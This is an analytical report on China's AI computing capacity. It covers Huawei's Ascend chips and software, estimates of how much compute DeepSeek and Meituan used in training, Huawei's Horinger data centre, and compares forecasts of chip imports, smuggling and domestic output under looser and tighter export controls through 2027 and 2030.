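Software causes much of the loss. Developers program Nvidia's chips with a set of tools called CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out more than a decade later. According to Epoch AI's 2025 article, developers often describe CANN as unstable, badly documented and prone to frequent crashes. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to move their training code from CUDA to CANN.

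The best-known failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train a model called R2 on Ascends. Huawei's engineers came to help but could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. In DeepSeek's own tests, the Ascend 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 77% based on its specifications.

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, take a much more favourable view. They call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Their evidence includes the Ascend versions of six software libraries that DeepSeek released on 30 September 2026. Both accounts could be right, since the failed R2 run came before this work. But the libraries don't show that a large run would now succeed, and Shan and Patel write that Huawei has no frontier laboratory of its own to prove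 that its chips can train models.

Slow links between chips matter less than one might expect, at least for some models. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), traffic between the parts of its model does not hold up the arithmetic if a chip performs at most about 6.1 trillion operations for each gigabyte its links can carry. A 910C in Huawei's 384-chip system can perform about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has 400 gigabytes per second of link speed. That is about 3.8 trillion operations per gigabyte, which is within the limit.

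That result holds only inside one group of 384 chips. A cluster of 50,000 chips would need about 130 groups, connected by a separate network. Huawei's next system links 8,192 chips at a nominal 1,000 gigabytes per second each. According to Epoch AI, this is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and messages between distant chips may have to pass through narrower, crowded links.

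Cunningham splits the rate for Ascend training into two parts. While a run is making progress, the chips reach about 30% of peak, which Huawei reported for a carefully tuned run of its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascends. Failures, restarts and communication delays limit progress to between 40% and 75% of the time. The overall rate is therefore between 12% (30% × 40%) and 22.5% (30% × 75%) of peak.

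| Chips | Share of peak | Operations from 100,000 H100e in 90 days | Needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 30% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 43,000 H100e |
| Ascend, favourable case | 22.5% | 1.7 × 10^26 | 58,000 H100e (75,000 910Cs) |
| Ascend, unfavourable case | 12% | 0.9 × 10^26 | 108,000 H100e (141,000 910Cs) |

The unfavourable case may be closer to the truth. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as a 910C, although it is only about three times as fast on paper. The table's rates imply a factor of eight at 12% and about four at 22.5%. The 30% from Pangu Ultra is also Huawei's own figure, and it comes from a much smaller cluster than a 10^26 run would need.

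### DeepSeek's V3 and V4

DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3, its model of December 2024, in 2.788 million hours of H800 time. At 30% of peak:

2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 30% ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 operations

About 1,300 H800s could have completed this training run in 90 days. Even with the 50% that ChinaTalk adds for underreporting, the run would have used less than a twentieth of 10^26 FLOP.

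DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes on 24 April 2026. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which divide their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) among many "experts" and use only a few for each token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token, while V4-Flash uses 13 billion. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion.

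DeepSeek's token and parameter counts allow an estimate that doesn't depend on chip-hours. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more:

V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations

The formula leaves out some operations, such as those that compare tokens with one another, so it gives only the order of magnitude. Training V4-Pro took about three times as many operations as training V3, and about 4,200 H100e running at 30% of peak could have done it in 90 days.

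These figures cover pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Much of post-training consists of generating and scoring trial answers. This is similar to serving users, and many separate copies of the model can do it in parallel. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then used them to teach a single model. A developer can therefore do much of its post-training on scattered groups of weaker chips.

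The distinction matters for V4 because public statements about its hardware are vague. DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Ascend, and Huawei said its Ascend 950 systems would support the model. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips were used for some of the training, but Huawei's statement did not name the stage. *DeepSeek-V4* shows that DeepSeek tested one important piece of code on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The code made the model up to 1.96 times as fast at generating trial answers for post-training. This is good evidence that V4 runs on Ascends, but not that DeepSeek pretrained it on them.

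The founder of DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng, provided another clue in July 2026, when he answered investors' questions for about four hours and a transcript leaked. Cunningham reports that Liang put DeepSeek's allocation at roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. The comparison is plausible:

4,000 × 2.5 = 10,000 H100e

16,000 × 0.51 ≈ 8,000 H100e if all are Ascend 950s

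16,000 × 0.77 ≈ 12,000 H100e if all are 910Cs

At the Ascend rates in the table, 10,000 H100e could pretrain V4-Pro in 50 to 95 days. The size of the fleet therefore doesn't rule out pretraining on Huawei chips, although DeepSeek could hardly have served its users on the same chips at the same time. Cunningham thinks the fleet could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current traffic and much of its post-training, but that DeepSeek still seems to keep Nvidia chips for its most important runs. The leaked transcript doesn't establish when the chips arrived.

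The clearest case of V4 training on Ascends is small. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained the full V4-Pro, which DeepSeek had already pretrained, on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The cluster equals about 770 H100e. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) adds that Chinese chipmakers do well at running models but struggle with the far more complex work of training them.

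Reports about DeepSeek's next steps conflict. In September, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs planned for Inner Mongolia would serve users, and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on them. Two months later, STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the 950 as the core hardware for that run. DeepSeek may have changed its plans, or it may intend to train on other 950s. If it used all 160,000 of the Inner Mongolia chips for one run, they would provide about 82,000 H100e and perform between 0.8 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

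### Models trained only on Chinese chips

In January 2024, iFlytek's Spark 3.5 became the first large language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware. But Epoch AI's data covers 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, and developers trained more than 90% of them on Western chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as only beginning to power training runs.

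The largest claim comes from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery and local-services company. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, using more than 35 trillion tokens. Meituan didn't name the chip but said each had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB. This rules out Huawei's 910C and 950, which have at least 96 GB, and suggests the 64 GB Ascend 910B or a similar chip from another Chinese company.

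Cunningham checked whether the claim is plausible. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token on average, so the formula gives about 1.0 × 10^25 operations, close to V4-Pro's total. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would have taken 33 times as many operations. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 1.7 million chip-days on 910Bs, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. To finish that quickly at 30% of peak, the run would have needed to make progress 60% to 70% of the time, near the top of the range Cunningham allows.

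Meituan says it never had to roll the model back to an earlier saved version. It also describes features that fit the hardware, such as storing common token patterns in memory to save arithmetic and dividing the work among chips in six ways. The account is consistent, and it is the best evidence so far that a Chinese company can pretrain a model of this size without Nvidia. But Meituan has not published the run's length, failure rate or share of peak speed, so the 33-day figure is Cunningham's estimate. Outside benchmarks place LongCat near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, and well below the leading systems.

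The run was also small. Its 50,000 910Bs equal about 16,000 H100e, less than 1% of mainland China's stock at the end of 2025. The run shows that Chinese engineers can keep 50,000 weak chips working together, which is stronger evidence of progress than the number of operations it used.

An outsider needs the same details to test other claims of domestic training, including those about the GLM models from Zhipu, a Beijing developer. The number of chips, the number of tokens and the parameters used per token are enough for a rough check. A claim that a company "trained" a model on Ascends could mean anything from post-training on 1,000 chips to a full pretraining run, unless it specifies the stage.

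Cunningham also considers a larger model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained on, so Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat and estimates about 2.4 × 10^25 operations (the formula alone gives 2.2 × 10^25). Training K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146, compared with about five days on 50,000 GB300s. If Huawei delivers half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, there would be enough for such a cluster, provided one developer could get 50,000 of them.

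### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is among the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite pictures that it had about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for its computers by August 2026.

As with the Johor campus, Epoch AI worked out the site's power from its cooling equipment. It then estimated the mix of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the time between sale and installation. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the result at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Epoch AI checked its estimate against the capacity of the site's electrical substation and backup generators.

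Epoch AI's count assumes that racks are about 76% occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If the racks were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e. A fourth building should open around the end of December and raise the estimate to 104,000, and Epoch AI projects 141,000 for early 2028.

The Horinger campus has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the SpaceXAI site at 1.1 million H100e on 946 megawatts. Horinger, at 170 megawatts, therefore uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 0.85 at Colossus 2. With the same chips as Colossus 2, Horinger's power would support about 200,000 H100e, so chips limit the site more than electricity does.

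At the Ascend rates above, all of Horinger could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 64 to 120 days. Colossus 2 could do it in about three and a half days at 30% of peak. Neither site is likely to give all its chips to one run. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI share Colossus 2. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) say that Horinger probably serves many kinds of users, though they also note that Huawei equips it with servers meant mainly for training and running large models.

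### Compute shortage or efficient models

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best American models by about three to six months in reasoning. Analysts disagree about how much of this lag comes from a chip shortage.

Several pieces of evidence support the shortage explanation. Eric Xu has said that Huawei can't meet demand at home, which suggests that Chinese developers would use more chips if they could get them. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs. Epoch AI also found, in data up to January 2025, that the number of operations used to train leading Chinese models had grown 2.9 times a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 times elsewhere. At those rates, the gap would widen by about 65% a year.

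Those who doubt it point out that good models no longer need enormous training runs. K3, which some Western commentators rank with the leading models, used perhaps a quarter of 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Anthropic said that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26. This weakens any argument that China lags because it can't assemble a big enough cluster for the final run. A Chinese company with 43,000 H100e of Nvidia chips could complete a 10^26 run in 90 days, and Huawei could do so at Horinger in about two to four months.

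The final run is only part of the work, however. A developer first tests designs and data on smaller models, abandons some of them, and later post-trains the result. Cunningham thinks that the final run may take a fifth or less of the total. A programme that ends in a run of 10^26 would then need at least 5 × 10^26 operations:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (989 trillion × 30% × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 53,000 H100e for a full year

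With Ascends, the requirement is 71,000 to 134,000 H100e. Horinger, used for nothing else, could support roughly one such programme a year, and Colossus 2 about twenty. DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Ascends could support about one programme the size of V4-Pro's, with no chips left to serve users. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, so it is not quite this constrained, but it can try far fewer ideas than a laboratory with a share of Colossus 2.

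The conclusion depends on the one-fifth share, which is a judgement. ChinaTalk adds only about 50 million H100e-hours for research beyond the production runs, compared with 298 million for all training in China, although its production figure also allows for failed runs and smaller tests. If research needs are that small, several Chinese companies could do 10^26 runs, and the lag must have other causes. If Cunningham is right, ChinaTalk has probably underestimated how many chips China needs for training. Anthropic's experience supports the larger figure. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in the same December statement that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

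A shortage of chips for experiments would explain why Chinese laboratories can train models nearly as large as American ones and still lag behind. It doesn't explain why they lag by only months when one American site has 14 times Horinger's computing power. Efficient designs are part of the reason, and followers may need fewer experiments because others have already shown which approaches work.

Post-training could also help Chinese developers. DeepSeek's July update of V4-Flash kept the same design and size, and DeepSeek says it beat the much larger V4-Pro preview on several coding and agent tests after only additional post-training. Ascend chips are at less of a disadvantage in post-training than in pretraining. But post-training uses the same chips that serve customers, so a company short of chips has to choose between improving its next model and serving the current one.

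## Projections under looser and tighter controls

A projection of China's AI compute starts with the existing stock and adds the chips that Chinese companies are expected to make, import legally, smuggle in and rent abroad. Governments can change imports and leases within weeks, whereas controls on factory tools and memory affect Chinese output over years. Most forecasters therefore use a single estimate of Chinese output and vary the imports, so an error in that estimate affects every scenario.

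### How the unit changes the ratio

Forecasters often report a ratio of American to Chinese compute, which depends heavily on the unit. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei to make 1.5 million, a ratio of about 4. In H100e the same chips come to 23 million and 880,000, a ratio of 26. China's share is larger when measured in electricity, because less efficient chips draw more power for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China's share of world AI compute at about 11% in gigawatts, while Epoch AI's own figure in H100e is just over 5%.

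Some forecasts measure compute in B300-equivalents (B300e), named after Nvidia's top Blackwell chip of 2025. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) converts 6.89 million B300e into 26.1 million H100e, or about 3.8 H100e per B300e. That rate fits the B300's speed with 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the rate is only about 2.5. Huawei's 910C has no built-in support for shorter formats, so it runs no faster with them. IFP's rate therefore makes Blackwells look about 50% stronger relative to the 910C than the 8-bit rate would.

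### Four forecasts for 2026

IFP wrote in October 2025, when Washington was considering sales of the B30A, a Chinese version of Blackwell with half the B300's performance at about half its price. IFP estimated that a Chinese developer could match a B300 training cluster with B30As for about 20% more money. It assumed that American designers would produce 6.89 million B300e in 2026, that the United States would get 75% of whatever did not go to China, and that Chinese companies would make 167,000 B300e. With no sales and no smuggling:

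6.89 million × 75% ≈ 5.17 million B300e for the United States

5.17 million ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

IFP then varied the number of chips going to China. If supply is elastic, factories make extra chips for Chinese buyers, but if it is inelastic, every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers.

| American chips going to China in 2026 | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
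|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| 4% of American output, all smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all American designers' planned output | 1.6 | 0.9 (China ahead) |

Smuggling alone cuts the ratio by more than half, because 4% of American output is 276,000 B300e, more than IFP expected China to make.

Two months later McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, looked at the H200. He assumed that Nvidia would sell China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. For Huawei he used a median case of 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and a high case of twice as many. The 2026 chips are half 910Cs and half 950s, and the 2027 chips are all 950s. His high case converts to:

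2026: (1 million × 0.77) + (1 million × 0.51) = 1.28 million H100e

2027: 4 million × 0.51 ≈ 2.0 million H100e

Three million H200s equal 3 million H100e, so McGuire concluded they would exceed what China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029.

IAPS based its figure of over 250% more processing power on sales at the full cap of 890,000 H200s. It also calculated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as Colossus 2 had in March.

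Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling paper, forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300e in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to make up about 60% and Huawei's domestically made Ascends about 25%. Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through front companies would supply the rest. He left out rented chips, although he noted that one cluster ByteDance shares with Oracle in Southeast Asia might reach 250,000 B300e.

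### The forecasts against the record of 2026

The next table compares the forecasts with the 2026 estimates calculated above. The ranges for Grunewald come from counting a B300 as either 2.5 or 3.8 H100e, since his summary doesn't give a conversion rate.

| Source | Legal imports in 2026 (H100e) | Chinese-made chips in 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| IFP | 0 to 12 million, depending on the scenario | 630,000 |
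| McGuire | 3 million | 640,000 to 1.28 million (Huawei only) |
| IAPS | 890,000 | Under 360,000 (implied by the 250%) |
| Grunewald | 480,000 to 730,000 | 200,000 to 300,000 (Huawei only) |
| Estimated outcome | 30,000 to 70,000 | 690,000 to 1.15 million |

Every forecast that assumed H200 sales overstated deliveries by a factor of at least about 7. McGuire and IAPS calculated the effect of a given volume of sales, and their calculations still hold for the volumes they assumed. But sales at either volume required Beijing's consent as well as Washington's. McGuire called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and IFP expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's chips to be short-lived or to shrink, but Beijing was still holding back large-scale imports in November 2026.

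Chinese output was higher than most forecasts, mainly because forecasters who worked from HBM supply missed the 950PR. At IFP's own conversion rate, its forecast for Huawei runs from 235,000 to 606,000 H100e (the 2.5 rate makes it look a third smaller). Only the top end overlaps with the 540,000 to 880,000 H100e that Huawei probably made. SemiAnalysis had already published an estimate of around 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025 when McGuire described that number as twice the highest public estimate, and IDC's later count agreed with SemiAnalysis's estimate.

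Grunewald's total was the most accurate, because two errors roughly cancelled out. He projected 320,000 B300e, which equals 800,000 to 1.2 million H100e, against an estimated outcome of 1.24 million. He expected H200s to make up 60% of the total and Huawei chips 25%, but their estimated shares were about 4% and 60%.

IFP's ratio can be recalculated with the same estimates. If the world added 30 million H100e in 2026 and China got 1.24 million of them, IFP's 75% American share of the rest is about 21.6 million, or 17 times China's addition. That falls between the ratios of 11 and 31 in IFP's two ban scenarios, even though Washington allowed sales all year. The comparison is rough because IFP's unit favours American chips.

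### Chinese memory and Huawei's output to 2030

Epoch AI's September 2026 model projects further ahead, using SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM each month: 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In the model, Huawei's share of that memory falls from 75% to 65% as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

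The model splits Nvidia's lead into the amount of usable memory and the performance that each company gets from a gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei on Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Arithmetic per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total arithmetic (first row × second row) | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
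| Total memory bandwidth (first row × fourth row) | 71 times | 32 times |

China's memory supply catches up quickly in this model, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, which offsets much of the gain. Huawei comes closer when output is measured by bandwidth, reaching about 3% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

Smuggling would not close the gap with Nvidia either. Epoch AI tested a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output rises to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling that much memory implausible because it would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At grey-market prices it would probably cost more than $100 billion.

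Epoch AI's calculation for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that by the end of that year Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month, well above one published estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. Under these assumptions, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030, only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

At that scale, compute dies could run short as well as memory. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. If 40% of the older 665 mm² dies work and one package in five fails, each wafer yields about 33 Ascend 950s, or 17 H100e:

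80,000 × 12 × 17 ≈ 16 million H100e a year

Output of 12 million to 18 million would take between three quarters and slightly more than all of that capacity. SMIC will probably have more lines and a denser process by 2030, but it also has to make phone chips and other companies' AI chips.

The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the Ascend 960DT will arrive in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late in the year. The 960 is about twice as fast as the 950. But Huawei is short of memory, so an early launch raises Huawei's total compute only if the new chip needs less than twice the memory of the chip it replaces.

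### More optimistic forecasts

Banks and brokers expect much more from Chinese chipmakers. UBS forecasts that Chinese companies will hold 88% of their home market by 2028 and ship more than 10 million accelerators in 2030, according to 世界新聞網's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. Morgan Stanley expects their home market share to be 86% by 2030, according to 聯合新聞網.

These forecasts conflict with Epoch AI's less than they seem to. A company can hold 88% of a market that is short of chips, particularly if the government keeps foreign rivals out. UBS's 10 million chips would add up to 1.7 million H100e at the speed of the smaller Chinese firms' current cards (0.17 H100e each), and to about 10 million H100e at the speed of an Ascend 960, slightly below Epoch AI's optimistic range.

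The research firm Bernstein makes a bolder claim, that Chinese supply will cover 39% of national demand in 2026 and more than 100% by 2028. 莊, in *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%*, an account of Bernstein's figures as *The Economist* published them, gives a growth rate of 74% a year for domestic sales. Two years at that rate give:

39% × 1.74 × 1.74 ≈ 118% of 2026 demand

Supply would therefore overtake demand in 2028 only if demand grew by less than about 9% a year. If demand doubled each year, Chinese chipmakers would cover about 30% of it, less than they do now. Bernstein may expect supply to grow faster than the 74% implies, but a surplus by 2028 looks unlikely because Chinese use of AI is growing so quickly.

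*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that China's industry ministry, MIIT, wants the country to have 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power by 2030, with $532 billion of investment over five years. At 16-bit precision, that is a total national stock of about 9.9 million H100e. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes more than that in 2030 alone.

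### Whether sales slow China's chip industry

Supporters of chip sales argue that each Nvidia chip sold in China takes an order and its revenue from Huawei. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler of BIS said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. 莊's article attributes Huawei's rise more to substitution that the export controls forced on Chinese buyers than to success in open competition.

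IFP replies that demand does not limit Huawei. If Alibaba buys H200s instead of Ascends, Huawei can sell those Ascends to another waiting customer. The 2026 shortage of Ascends supports this, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up with Huawei's orders. IFP adds that Beijing can create demand at any time by keeping American chips out of certain uses, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 is consistent with this.

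On this view, Washington would slow Huawei more by restricting tools and memory. IFP recommends banning all sales to China of immersion lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on advanced chips. In October 2025 Chinese factories could still buy some older models capable of making 7 nm dies. A Huawei-backed start-up has built a Chinese prototype, but analysts quoted by 聯合新聞網 think volume production is several years away. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates this market, sold its first commercial immersion machine in 2003, 15 years before TSMC began 7 nm production.

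IFP's reply is convincing as long as the shortage lasts. If the surplus Bernstein forecasts arrived in 2028, imported chips would start to take sales from Huawei, and the case for selling them to China would become stronger.

H200 sales to China might slow the improvement of Huawei's software without reducing its chip output. Nvidia improved its software partly because leading AI companies kept finding its faults, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei. A laboratory that gets H200s for training has less reason to spend months fixing problems on Ascends, even if Huawei sells every chip it makes. Nobody has measured this effect, and too few H200s reached the mainland in 2026 to test it.

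### Three scenarios for the end of 2027

The scenarios below start from the middle estimate for the end of 2026, which is 3.1 million H100e in mainland China and 1.03 million rented abroad. They all use the same figure for Chinese-made chips in 2027, because memory limits their production whatever happens to imports.

Huawei's output on Chinese HBM follows from the wafer forecasts. Chips finished in 2027 use memory wafers started between August 2026 and July 2027, about 385,000 of them if capacity rises steadily, compared with about 110,000 for 2026. Huawei's claim on CXMT and the smaller XMC together falls from the equivalent of 85% of CXMT's output to 80%:

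385,000 ÷ 110,000 × (80% ÷ 85%) ≈ 3.3

240,000 Ascend 950DTs × 3.3 ≈ 790,000 chips ≈ 400,000 H100e

Another 750,000 chips with ordinary memory would add 380,000 H100e, and smuggled HBM would add 40,000 at Epoch AI's 2026 rate. The total is 820,000 H100e, little more than in 2026, because the stockpile of foreign HBM will have run out. McGuire's median case of 2 million Ascend 950s gives about 1 million H100e, and the scenarios use 0.9 million. China's 1.65 million cards in 2025 would have to grow 43% a year to reach UBS's 10 million in 2030. At that rate, the smaller Chinese firms would add about 290,000 H100e, up from 200,000. This brings the total added by Chinese-made chips to 1.2 million H100e.

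The scenarios differ as follows:

- **Controls as they stand.** Nvidia ships no H200s. Some foreign data centres drop their Chinese customers, but other leases get licences or move to the United States, which the November rule does not cover, so rented capacity stays flat. Smuggling continues at the middle estimate for 2026.
- **Looser sales.** Nvidia sells the full 890,000 H200s and Beijing admits them. Smuggling halves because buyers have a legal source.
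- **Enforced remote-access limits.** BIS refuses most licences and Congress closes the American route. A quarter of rented capacity survives, in small leases and exempt recommender systems. Smuggling returns to its 2025 level as firms look for replacements.

| Million H100e | Controls as they stand | Looser sales | Enforced remote-access limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In mainland China, end of 2026 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
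| Chinese-made chips added | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| H200s added | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Smuggled chips added | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| In mainland China, end of 2027 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| Total, end of 2027 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

The changes in smuggling and the survival of a quarter of leases are assumptions, and the totals do not subtract failed chips. The starting stock could be anywhere from 2.7 million to 3.6 million, a range wider than the gap between any two neighbouring scenarios. The order of the scenarios is therefore more reliable than the totals. Measured by memory bandwidth, the 890,000 H200s would count as about 1.3 million H100s, so the table understates how much looser sales would matter for running models.

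If Washington withdrew the November rule, rented chips could add much more to the total than H200 sales. ServerNews reports an IFP forecast, made before the rule, that remote access would grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That increase is twice the H200 cap. Adding it to the looser-sales case would bring the total to 8.1 million H100e, close to IFP's forecast of 8.8 million, of which about 65% would be on American-designed chips.

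Even that increase may be too low. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. At the Supermicro case's $17,700 per H100e, that is 2.5 million to 3.5 million H100e. But the revenue includes networking equipment, and some of the affected data centres would also have served customers from other countries. Nvidia expects to sell the chips elsewhere. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

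China's share of world compute falls in all three scenarios. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that China would keep a steady share of about 12% while the world stock grew tenfold, to roughly 100 million H100e, by December 2027. If the world stock reaches that size, China's share would be 5% to 6% under the three totals.
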